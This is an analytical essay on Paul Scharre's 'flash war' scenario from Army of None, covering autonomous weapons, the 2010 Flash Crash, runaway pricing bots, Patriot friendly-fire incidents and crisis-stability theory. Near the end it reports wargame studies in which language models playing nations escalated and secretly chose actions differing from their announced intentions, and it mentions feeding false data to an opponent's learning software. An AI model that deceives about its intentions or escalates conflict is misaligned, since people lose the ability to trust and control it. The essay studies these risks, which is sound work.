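# The flash war scenario in Paul Scharre's Army of None (2018)

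## The book and its flash war scenario

A flash war is a hypothetical escalation between states in which autonomous weapons or software react to one another too fast for people to control. The name plays on the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and rebounded in under half an hour while trading algorithms traded with one another. In *Army of None*, a 2018 book about autonomous weapons, Paul Scharre asks whether something similar could happen between armed forces. He thinks it unlikely that a physical war would spiral out of control in seconds, but he calls a flash cyberwar, in which the same process happens inside computer networks, a real possibility.

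Scharre is a former Army Ranger who served in Iraq and Afghanistan. As a civilian analyst at the Pentagon, he led the group that drafted the official US policy on autonomy in weapons, which does not ban autonomous weapons. In 2014 he began running a project on the ethics of autonomy at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a bipartisan think tank in Washington, and he was still there when the book came out. Much of the book is reportage. He watches drone swarms fight mock battles over California and interviews engineers, naval officers, lawyers and campaigners for a ban. A good part of his material on flash war comes from those interviews. The book describes AI's abilities as of 2018 or earlier.

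### Three degrees of autonomy

Scharre classifies weapons by how much a person can still intervene once they are operating. A semiautonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has chosen. At the Carnegie Council's *Army of None* event in May 2018, he gave the example of an anti-radar missile on a Navy fighter. The pilot fires at a known enemy radar, and the missile's sensor guides it to the target. The pilot cannot recall the missile, but it flies only briefly and can go wrong only within a small area.

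A supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships against missiles and aircraft, works this way in its automatic mode, and its crew can prevent a launch by cutting the power at the hardware level. More than thirty countries had defensive weapons of this kind in 2018, because a salvo of missiles can arrive faster than a crew could approve shots one at a time.

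A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets with no person able to intervene in time. Scharre's example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that can search an area hundreds of kilometres across for up to two and a half hours and attack the enemy radars it finds. Turkey, China, India and South Korea have bought it, and China has reportedly built its own version. The Harpy and the Navy missile both home in on radar signals, but the Harpy is freer to search for them, so whoever launches it need not know that any radar is there.

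In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) explained why a weapon's degree of autonomy matters so much for safety. He defined a system's damage potential as the harm it could do between the moment it starts to fail and the moment a person can correct it. That depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the gap lasts. A semiautonomous weapon stops after each engagement and waits for approval, so the gap is short. With a supervised weapon, the gap lasts as long as the operator needs to notice the fault, understand it and act, plus any communications delay. A fully autonomous weapon could, in the worst case, keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

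Supervision therefore becomes less useful as the operator has less time to respond. If an engagement ends before the operator understands it, a supervised weapon behaves in practice like a fully autonomous one. Scharre made the same point about the people who oversee high-speed trading, comparing them to an inattentive driver in a self-driving car who has a steering wheel but no real control.

Fully autonomous weapons are rare but not new. Scharre told the Carnegie Council audience that in the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that flew over the horizon and searched for Soviet ships by itself. The Navy retired it in the 1990s. Scharre considers the amount of firepower that machines might be given in future, with nobody able to intervene, unprecedented. In chapter 12 of the book, he compares fielding an offensive fully autonomous weapon to setting an Aegis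 ship to fire automatically, pointing it at an area without communications and having everyone on board leave. He asked Captain Galluch, a naval officer with thirty years' experience, what he thought of an Aegis with nobody supervising it. It was the only question in a four-hour interview that Galluch couldn't answer immediately.

### From a patrol to a war

Army of None discusses flash war in several places but never narrates one from first shot to last. In the introduction, Scharre raises the idea in a single question, "Could autonomous weapons lead to a 'flash war'?" Part IV, titled "Flash War", develops it in two chapters, one on the stock market and military patrols (chapter 13) and one on computer networks (chapter 14). Scharre returns to it in chapter 18, on autonomous weapons and stability. Years later, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he still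 posed it as a question. The sequence that follows is therefore drawn from several parts of the book, with a few details from other authors.

The scenario starts in peacetime, with rival forces patrolling the same contested area. Scharre mentions American encounters with Russian warplanes over Syria and the Black Sea and with Iranian fast boats, but the Senkaku Islands fit the scenario best. China and Japan both claim these uninhabited rocks in the East China Sea. In 2013 China flew a drone over them, and Japan sent an F-15 fighter to intercept it. The drone eventually left. Japan then announced that it would shoot down any drone entering its territory, a more aggressive rule than the one it applied to aircraft with pilots. China replied that it would treat an attack on its drones as an "act of war" and would "strike back".

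That episode shows two governments publicly committing themselves in advance to a fight over an aircraft with no one in it. It is not evidence about machines, since people made every decision and nobody fired. Scharre argues that the danger depends on whether the territory is contested. Israel, Syria, Turkey and Pakistan have all shot down foreign drones without a wider conflict, perhaps, he suggests, because nobody disputed whose airspace it was. The Pakistani case fits this explanation poorly, because Pakistan shot down the alleged Indian drone over Kashmir, which both countries claim, and no war followed.

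The scenario also involves permission to fire in self-defence, a seemingly modest authority that a careful official would approve. Scharre has explained why a navy might grant it, using the example of the Sea Hunter, a $20 million US ship that can track submarines with no one aboard. If an enemy jams its communications and tries to board it, the ship will be captured unless it defends itself on its own. The worry has some basis, since China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016, though it soon returned the drone. In his 2016 report, Scharre wrote that a limited and proportionate right of self-defence for vehicles that lose contact "might be warranted".

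One armed drone following such a rule is a small problem. Heather Roff, who worked on the ethics of emerging technology at Arizona State University, told Scharre that she worried less about the "isolated individual platform" than about networks of machines acting together. In her example, India and Pakistan each have an autonomous system patrolling the same stretch of their border. Each system has some permission to escalate in self-defence and is connected to other systems. Roff said "that could escalate very quickly." Because the systems are connected, a shot at one patrol becomes a signal to the rest of the force, which turns a local exchange into a general one.

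Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, list plausible triggers for a clash between two drone swarms facing each other in a crisis: sun glint that the software mistakes for a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side, or a malfunction. The software has a split second to evade or shoot, and waiting may mean losing the swarm. Scharre calls this kind of weakness brittleness, a system's tendency to fail badly in conditions its designers did not foresee. He adds in chapter 12 that a flaw in one machine is likely to be present in every machine of the same type. Unlike a single nervous sentry, a fleet with a shared software fault could make the same mistake in many places.

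The first shot may be an error, but the other side's machines detect a real attack and have the authority to return fire. Their fire then appears to confirm the false alarm that started the exchange. The exchange can continue without another malfunction because each response follows the rules its owners wrote, and political leaders get involved last. In NPR's April 2018 interview *Autonomous Weapons Would Take Warfare To A New Domain, Without Humans*, Scharre gave the shortest version of the scenario, in which the algorithms interact, the robots start shooting at each other, "and then humans are scrambling to put a lid back on it." He writes in the book that if people have died by then, it may be hard for either government to back down.

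The process needs fewer steps in computer networks. Chapter 14 covers automated hacking back, in which software counterattacks the source of a cyberattack without human approval. If two states both had such software, one intrusion could set off attack and counterattack within milliseconds, and no ship or missile would have to travel. Many attackers also work through hijacked computers, so the counterattack could hit third parties. Scharre calls automated hacking back theoretical, with no publicly known examples, though he notes that it is hard to be sure in such a secretive field.

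A physical flash war requires several conditions at once. Both sides need autonomous weapons, and Altmann and Sauer concede that the mechanism does not operate against an opponent who has none. Both must deploy them close to each other in peacetime with permission to fire. Scharre reported in 2018 that no nation had said outright that it was building autonomous weapons, but he expected jamming and the value of speed to push armed forces toward them. Neither side can have tested its software against the other's, which is a safe assumption because rivals do not share their code. Nobody can have the power to halt the fighting. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent of the automatic circuit breakers that stop trading on stock exchanges when prices move too fast. The assumption most open to doubt is that the shooting would happen too fast for the people in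 charge to control.

NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, printed a more cinematic version by other writers in its journal *PRISM*. In this fictional account of a war between the United States and China, an American AI system warns that China may be about to strike islands in the South China Sea, and at 5:15 US leaders approve a show of force. A Chinese system classifies the show of force as preparation for an attack and recommends striking first. China's leaders agree at 5:20. People approve every step and the machines only advise, so a rule requiring human approval before firing would not have prevented this war, although it would have prevented the one in Roff's example.

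### Its place in the argument

Part V of the book is about the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, with a chapter each on the laws of war, morality and stability. The flash war scenario belongs to the chapter on stability and is the strategic reason for caution.

The flash war objection differs from the legal and moral objections because it applies even to a weapon that never harms a civilian. A weapon that fires only at warships could still start a war with one wrong shot. The legal objection, that a weapon cannot tell civilians from soldiers, gets weaker as the software improves. The moral objection still holds after some of that improvement, and Scharre illustrates it from his service in Afghanistan. A girl of five or six circled his sniper team while reporting its position to the Taliban. The laws of war would have allowed the team to shoot her because she was taking part in hostilities.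 None of them considered it, but a robot that followed the law exactly would have killed her.

Scharre had framed the problem this way in the 2016 report, where he assumed that the weapons could be used lawfully and asked whether they would be safe. He admitted that the assumption was contestable but thought it already held in a few settings, such as under the sea, where there are no civilians to hit. Rival navies also meet in those settings, so the strategic objection applies fully where the legal one is weakest.

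### Earlier versions of the idea

Scharre made the flash war widely known, but there is no good reason to credit him with the phrase. Alexander Velez-Green (2015) used it three years before the book came out, in *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, an essay for the news site Defense One. Velez-Green was then a research intern in a CNAS programme on future warfare, which Scharre was directing by February 2016. The two may well have talked about it, and their texts don't show who thought of it first.

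The essay already contains most of the book's argument, and it goes further than the book on cyberwar. In its scenario, Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's defences trace the intrusion and attack A's systems, A's defences hit back, and the growing volume of attacks trips automatic thresholds that widen the retaliation to new networks. Velez-Green argues that even if people notice early, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate even though both would gain if they cooperated. Whichever country stops hacking back first leaves itself exposed. On this account, faster human reactions would not be enough, because the operators would also need some reason to trust the enemy. The same month, as Scharre records in chapter 14, the ethicist Patrick Lin warned at the United Nations that autonomous cyberweapons could escalate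 a conflict automatically.

Scharre's 2016 report describes a similar danger without using the term "flash war". He uses the Flash Crash as a model for what competing autonomous systems might do to each other and warns that a loss of control could make a crisis spiral. In April 2016 he was scheduled to speak on "risk and strategic stability" at a side event in Geneva, UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), on the same panel as Roff. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, organised the event because it thought the debate had focused on the legal and ethical risks of weapons that work as intended and had paid little attention to accidents and strategy.

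Frank Sauer, a German international relations scholar, reached the same conclusion in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, also from 2016. He argued that trading algorithms were a warning of how a crisis might turn into a war that nobody could control. His 2017 article with the physicist Jürgen Altmann develops the argument in full, again without the phrase, and cites work on autonomous weapons and stability going back to 2004.

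By 2018 several sources had discussed the idea of a flash war, but they are less independent than they look. Velez-Green, Altmann and Sauer, and Scharre all rely on nearly the same incidents: false missile warnings in the Cold War, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon, and the Flash Crash. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence beyond those incidents, and much depends on how well a few mishaps, two of them commercial, apply to armed forces.

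## Past failures of trading software, pricing bots and weapons

The flash war argument relies more on the Flash Crash than on any other incident, and people still disagree about what caused the crash. Scharre mostly follows the official account, from a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulators of shares and futures. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote that account at length in *The Flash Crash* (2017).

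### The Flash Crash

Prices were already swinging sharply on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, partly because of the European debt crisis, and buyers were scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Scharre identifies the seller, "a mutual fund complex" in the official report, as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. People at the firm decided to sell but left the execution to a program, which aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes, though one that size normally took hours.

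High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. Each resale added to the volume, so the selling program sped up while the price was falling. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts, about 1,900 a second. The selling program averaged about 43 a second over the whole decline. By 2:45:28, buy orders waiting in the market totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

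The last drop was far too quick for a person to stop. Duffy (2010) told the US Senate on behalf of CME Group, which owns the exchange, that the price fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. Only 1,100 contracts changed hands. The exchange's software then halted E-mini trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to climb. But many individual shares kept falling for a while, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

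CME Group (2010) rejected the idea that one sale could have caused the crash, since the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the seller had set the program to about that share, and the volume included all the reselling among fast traders. CME Group also had an interest in defending its market. According to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), the market data firm Nanex raised a different objection, finding that most of the sale took place after the price had hit bottom. The official figures are consistent with this, since the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, but those contracts were worth $1.9 billion and were sold as the price fell.

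Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, found suggestive evidence that traders had stopped linking the E-mini to related markets during the 2010 flash crash, so the seller had to rely on local buyers. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, compared five crashes with the falls that their model predicted. The 2010 fall was larger than predicted, which they take as a sign that fast selling makes a temporary drop worse. They suggest that slower selling and less connected markets helped keep the 1929 crash smaller than predicted.

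The flash war argument depends less on who started the crash than on whether the programs made it worse by reacting to one another, and there is decent evidence that they did. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) cites an estimate that at the peak 95% of trading was a response to other trading. But Kirilenko and colleagues, who had the records of every E-mini account, found that the fast traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change when prices collapsed on 6 May. Their programs apparently did the same things that day as on the three days before. This suggests that the market could crash without the software malfunctioning, and that a test on an ordinary day might have found nothing wrong. The official report drew part of its narrative from an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

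Scharre calls smaller crashes of the same kind a normal event on Wall Street. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* notes that the SEC blames most of them on human error, such as a mistyped order, while other researchers blame feedback between programs. It is hard to estimate the odds of a war from how often these crashes happen. Trading programs meet millions of times a day, so even a very rare failure has many chances to occur, while rival patrols meet much less often.

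### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost over $460 million through a fault in its own software, with no rival involved. Knight had left an old, unused function in the program that sent its orders to market. The SEC later found that the firm had installed new code incorrectly in late July 2012 and that some orders then set off the old function. Because the function did not detect when an order had been filled, it kept sending the same orders again. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* reports that 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

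Scharre gets two details wrong, though neither affects his argument. He dates the failure to 31 July, but the SEC's order dates it to 1 August. He also writes that Knight was bankrupt within 45 minutes, while the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) says the losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy. Scharre himself writes that new investors rescued the firm, which its owners later sold.

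Knight is poor evidence for escalation, since nobody was fighting back, but it is better evidence about human control. Scharre reports that something was obviously wrong as soon as the market opened, and that Knight's engineers worked on it while the losses grew. They had no switch to turn the program off and needed 45 minutes to find the fault. So people can notice a failure while it is happening and still not work out how to stop it until it has done most of its damage.

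### A price war between two bots

The Flash Crash had too many causes for anyone to isolate the escalation, but a 2011 price war on Amazon was simple enough to work out on paper. Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, noticed that two booksellers were asking absurd prices for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a genetics textbook. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* reports that the seller profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, which reset its own price several hours later to 1.270589 times profnath's.

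Both rules made some commercial sense. By undercutting its rival by 0.17%, profnath would be the cheapest. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and hoped its better reviews would attract a buyer, in which case it would have to buy a copy elsewhere and needed a margin. The trouble came from multiplying the two:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Each full round raised both prices by about 27%, so after *n* rounds a starting price of *P* became *P* × 1.268ⁿ. Prices grow without limit if the product of the two sellers' multipliers is above 1 and shrink towards zero if it is below 1, so nobody could have found the problem by checking either rule alone. Against profnath's rule, any markup above about 0.17% would have sent the prices up, although a small one would have taken years to produce strange prices.

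From an assumed starting price of $100, it takes about 52 rounds to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93. That is more than seven weeks at one round a day, under an hour at one a minute, and about a twentieth of a second at one a millisecond. The multipliers determine the number of rounds, so how long people have to notice depends on the time per round. Even at one round a day, the cheaper of the two copies already cost $1,730,045.91 when a colleague first looked, according to Eisen's recollection, quoted by Heer (2011) in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. That was about ten rounds before the peak, so if the price did start at $100, the loop had been running for about six weeks.

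The same arithmetic gives a rough test for the Flash Crash. The selling program sold nine contracts for every hundred traded in the previous minute. Without other trading, the loop could have kept growing only if each contract the program sold changed hands more than eleven times in the next minute. The 9% rule therefore could not have caused runaway selling without the fast traders' reselling.

Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* recounts that the price war ended on 18 April 2011, when somebody at profnath noticed and cut the price to $106.23. The other bot automatically followed, to $134.97. Profnath could stop first without harming itself, but Velez-Green's hacking scenario rests on the assumption that whichever side stops first leaves itself exposed. Prices can also rise forever if nobody buys, but armed forces would run out of missiles. The bots show that two rules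 that look harmless can create a runaway process, though the rules that armed forces would write may not multiply in this way.

### Software that nobody fully understands

The trading and pricing programs followed short rules that a person could read. Scharre expects future weapons to be harder to predict because armed forces will want to use neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules. In chapter 11 he interviews Jeff Clune, then an AI researcher at the University of Wyoming, whose team used software to evolve images that an object-recognition network would label with high confidence. The images looked to people like static or wavy lines, but the network classified them as objects such as a starfish or a cheetah with more than 99% confidence.

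According to Clune, such a network draws boundaries between the kinds of image it has seen and grows more confident the further a new image lies from a boundary, even in regions where it has no examples. Showing the network its mistakes did not fix the problem, because the researchers could always evolve more images that fooled it. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, concluded that nobody could know how a large network would respond to every possible input.

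Other networks often mislabelled the same images in the same way. That strengthens Scharre's point that machines of one type share their flaws. People vary more, and the Army researcher John Hawley told Scharre that another soldier in the same situation would probably assess it differently. Clune's result suggests that machines of different types could share a flaw too, so two rivals who built their systems separately might still have the same weakness.

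This evidence comes from laboratory work on image-recognition systems from before 2018. Researchers made the pictures on purpose, and the networks did about as well as people on ordinary photographs. The results are a reason to distrust testing, but they don't show how often a weapon would fail in the field. This kind of opacity also didn't cause the crash, Knight's losses or the price war, so those cases can't confirm this part of the argument.

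### Opponents who want the software to fail

Trading firms can at least test a new program on past market data without placing real trades. Armed forces would have no such record of an enemy's software, and the enemy would be looking for ways to trick theirs. Deception also occurs in markets, in a milder form. Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, used a program to place large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. The orders gave a false picture of supply and demand, and he profited when prices moved. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, including on the day of the Flash Crash.

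The US government had blamed Sarao for contributing to the crash. Fortune (2016) reported that Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, and his co-authors had studied that day's trading millisecond by millisecond and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. Scharre notes that Sarao's program was reportedly off during the steepest part of the fall, and suggests only that it may have made the market less stable beforehand. Sarao carried on for another five years, so manipulation like his evidently does not cause a crash every time. His case is better evidence that a person can exploit predictable software for years than that doing so causes crashes.

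In computer security, attackers can target the opposing software itself. David Brumley, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, led the team behind Mayhem, a program that finds and fixes security flaws on its own. In 2016 it won a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Brumley told Scharre about a further step he calls counter-autonomy, which he compares to poker, where "you play the opponent". His team built a working software repair that hid an attack on a common tool for analysing repairs. A rival who examined the repair with that tool would infect their own system. Another method would feed false data to an opponent's learning software until it learned the wrong lessons.

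The team did not use these techniques in the contest, and none of them is meant to start a war. But they undermine what a defence planner might assume, that a system will behave in a crisis as it did in exercises. An enemy who has found a flaw has good reason to keep it secret until the crisis.

### The Patriot and the lost drone

Scharre's closest military case is a series of friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq involving the Patriot, an American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. In the first, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet was not broadcasting the signal that should have identified it as friendly, and the Patriot crew's computer lacked the codes to read the signal anyway. The crew had seconds to decide, and they fired, killing Flight Lieutenants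 Kevin Main and Dave Williams. Testers had seen the same misclassification before the war, but nobody had fixed it or told the crews.

The Army then required crews to approve any shot at a radar-homing missile, but left the automatic mode available for ballistic missiles. On 2 April another battery's radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference from a second Patriot nearby. The commander ordered the launchers to be ready, and two interceptors launched immediately. They homed in on an American F/A-18 in the area and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The new approval rule addressed the previous accident but did not cover this one, because the false target appeared as a ballistic missile.

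Scharre gives the friendly-fire rate as 25%, or three of the twelve engagements involving Patriots. But in one of the three, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar, so Patriots themselves hit friendly aircraft in two of eleven engagements, about 18%. That figure is the share of Patriot engagements that went wrong, and it is a poor measure of the risk to any one friendly aircraft, because many flew past safely. The incidents do support his claim that having a person involved is not enough, since a human crew approved the first Patriot shot and a human order made the second possible. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

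The Patriot cases provide evidence about accidents but almost none about escalation, because the victims were allies, who had every reason to accept that they were mistakes. Better evidence of how rivals react comes from 2011, when the United States lost control of an RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone, over western Afghanistan. The drone appeared nearly intact on Iranian television. According to some reports, Iran had jammed its communications and faked its satellite navigation signal, which American sources angrily denied. The two governments did not go to war over the incident, but restraint was easy because the drone carried no weapons and nobody died.

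### Halting a market and halting a war

The five-second pause in the Flash Crash worked because every E-mini trade goes through one exchange. When the exchange's software detects a chain of orders that would move the price too far, it stops trading for everyone at once, so traders don't have to agree to stop and none of them loses by stopping first. During the pause they can place, change or cancel orders, and the market reopens with an auction.

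In 2012 regulators extended circuit breakers to individual shares. If a share's price stays outside a band around its recent average for more than fifteen seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. On one day in August 2015, these and similar circuit breakers tripped more than 1,200 times. They limit the damage but don't remove the cause, and a halt in one market may not protect another, as it failed to protect owners of individual shares in the 2010 crash. After that crash, the exchanges cancelled tens of thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

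Armed forces have no equivalent of a stock exchange's power to halt trading and cancel trades. Bradford Tousley, who ran a DARPA office, thought automated trading a "great analogy" for military automation but told Scharre that "there's no 'time out' in the military". No neutral body controls the fire between two navies, so none can pause it, and nobody can undo a sinking. A government could try to switch off its own weapons, but jamming might block the command, or the fault that made them fire might also make them ignore it. Even if the command got through, the other side's weapons would still be running.

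## Crisis theory, experiments and the book's proposed rules

No referee can halt a clash between armed forces, so the governments involved would have to stop it themselves. Chapter 18 of *Army of None* explains why they might fail. Scharre borrows his framework from American nuclear strategists of the 1950s, who feared that a country expecting a surprise attack might strike first, and that its rival, knowing this, might strike even sooner. Their work led to the idea of crisis stability, a condition in which a crisis becomes a war only if leaders choose it. A crisis is unstable if war could also begin through an accident, a misreading of the other side, a junior commander acting alone, or forces carrying out orders that leaders gave in advance. Autonomous weapons always act on orders given in advance, so this last risk applies even when they work properly.

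### Speed and control

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a premium on haste, an advantage for whoever shoots first or retaliates fastest, was "the greatest piece of mischief that can be introduced into military forces". Scharre's non-nuclear example is the anti-ship missile. A fleet that fires first sinks some of the enemy's ships, along with the missiles they would have fired back.

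A rough calculation shows why haste makes war more likely. Suppose a commander receives a warning of attack that has probability *p* of being real. Waiting costs *L* if the attack is real. Firing costs *W*, an unnecessary war, if it isn't. Firing looks better when

p × L > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (L + W)

If an unnecessary war would be four times as bad as losing the first exchange, the commander needs to be more than 80% sure that the warning is true before acting on it. If faster weapons make the enemy's first blow so damaging that the two outcomes are equally bad, the commander only needs to be more than 50% sure. Faster weapons also leave less time to check the warning.

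Leaders could lose control even if every machine worked properly. Suppose two patrols trade fire every two seconds, and each government needs ten minutes to hear about it, decide to stop and get the order through. The patrols could exchange fire 300 times in those ten minutes if their ammunition lasted, and the leaders would be responding to a battle that neither of them had chosen. CNAS (2021) noted that Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans write of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to direct.

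Scharre does not think all automation has this effect. Software that finds and identifies targets but leaves the decision to a person could give leaders more time. He also argues in chapter 19 that attackers need to carry out an attack quickly more than they need to decide on it quickly, since they can usually choose the time and place. On that view, the pressure to let machines make the decision comes mainly from defence against fast weapons, and from jamming.

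### Human judgement as a safety device

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites gave a false alarm of an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack. Scharre argues that Petrov could doubt the system as a whole, whereas a machine programmed to retaliate would have treated the satellite data as a reason to fire.

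His other main example is the Soviet submarine B-59. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped signalling depth charges to force it to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to Soviet sailors, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, happened to be aboard. His approval was also needed, and he reportedly refused to give it.

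The B-59 incident supports Scharre's argument less clearly than Petrov's case does. By Scharre's account, Moscow had authorised the captain to use the torpedo if depth charges blew a hole in the hull. The hull was intact, so a machine following that rule, with working sensors, would not have fired. The captain nearly launched the torpedo, and another man's judgement prevented it. The incident may better support requiring two people to agree, a delay of the kind Schelling recommended for weapons and the people who control them. US lawmakers took a similar view in the late 1980s, when they required an "affirmative human decision" before any missile defence system could intercept a rocket early in its ascent. An automatic system might have mistaken a satellite launch for an attack.

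Even a machine that carries out its orders perfectly may do something its owners no longer want. People tend to assume that they will want in the future what they want now, which psychologists call projection bias. David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, told Scharre that people predict their own preferences fairly well in familiar situations and badly in new ones. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary in 1962, recalled that before sending a U-2 spy plane over Cuba, he and the president's other senior advisers agreed to attack without even meeting if anyone shot it down. The plane was shot down on 27 October, but they changed their minds because the shooting might have been an accident. If they had programmed their first decision into weapons, the attack would have gone ahead.

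### Why autonomous weapons might calm a crisis

The same chapter contains several arguments on the other side. In the U-2 incident, the missile crew fired despite orders from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to leave American surveillance planes alone. A machine with that order would have let the plane pass, and Washington would have had no retaliation to reconsider. Three days earlier, the American general Thomas Power had broadcast his forces' heightened alert over an open radio channel, without authority and within Soviet hearing. A machine would not have departed from its orders in this way. But it would also carry out an old order that no longer made sense, much as officers in California did on 26 October, when they went ahead with a scheduled test of a long-range missile because nobody had told them to stop.

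Autonomous weapons could also make a first strike less attractive. If a country's drones need a person's approval for each shot, an enemy can disable them by attacking the satellites that carry the messages. Drones that can fight without a link remove that reason to attack the satellites. But if leaders want to stop fighting, they can't recall drones they can't communicate with. Scharre compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815, two weeks after their governments had signed a peace treaty in Europe.

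Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested that rigid machines might be useful in a game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because only the other driver can then avoid the crash. Horowitz imagined the 1962 blockade of Cuba with robotic American ships programmed to fire on any Soviet vessel that crossed the line. Washington would have had trouble proving that the ships were programmed this way, because it would have made the same claim if it were bluffing and would never have let Soviet inspectors read the code.

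Scharre's "mad robot theory" avoids that problem because it doesn't require proof of what the machines will do. If leaders think autonomous weapons are unpredictable, they may keep away from them. This works only if leaders fear the machines at least as much as they should, and Danks thought people would be bad at judging the risk, especially where one action triggers another. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also argues that users of a new technology often overrate it at first. Fear might persuade a government to keep its drones at home, but once both sides' drones are on patrol, it will not affect how the drones react to each other.

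### What the experiments tested

Researchers have since tested parts of this theory, mostly by studying how people react to automated weapons or by having AI models play national leaders. None of the experiments described here set two autonomous weapons against each other at machine speed.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested a nuclear version of the steering-wheel idea on British respondents. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Some respondents read that President Putin would decide whether to launch, and others read that a computer would launch automatically. The researchers surveyed 800 members of the public in 2023 and about 1,060 in 2024, using milder wording about the computer's role in the second survey. They then surveyed 117 members of parliament, who read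 both versions.

In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of a nuclear launch by about 12 percentage points, and the share of respondents strongly opposed to defying Russia rose from 10.9% to 20%. The MPs rated a launch about equally likely with automation (39.1%) and without it (38.5%), yet they were about 9 points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz later wrote in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Each effect was statistically significant in only two of the three surveys. The effect on credibility did not appear among MPs, and the effect on backing down was not significant in the second public survey.

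The study does not solve Horowitz's original problem, because respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. The public in the first survey thought an accidental launch was more likely with automation, by 13 points, but there was no significant difference among the MPs. If real leaders think like those MPs, they may not fear automation enough for the mad robot theory to work.

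The American research institute RAND came closer to Scharre's scenario with a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). People played the United States, Japan and China in a future where all three relied heavily on autonomous systems. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the moves later that year. Japan and the United States held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic, while China watched. On the advice of its AI, China then blockaded one Japanese port with one destroyer, which baffled the Americans. Next it sank an uncrewed cargo ship and shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths, and China fired missiles at their fleets.

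RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the published sequence of moves shows two other causes more clearly. The Americans could not understand what the Chinese AI was trying to achieve, and the Chinese players apparently thought it safe to attack uncrewed machines. RAND also found that players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, which suggests that governments might give machines more freedom just when a crisis becomes dangerous. However, this was a single game in which people imagined how the machines would behave.

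More recent studies have used language models as the players. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) summarises, AI agents ran eight fictional nations, and all five models tested escalated to some degree, even from neutral starting conditions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side knew this was an accident.

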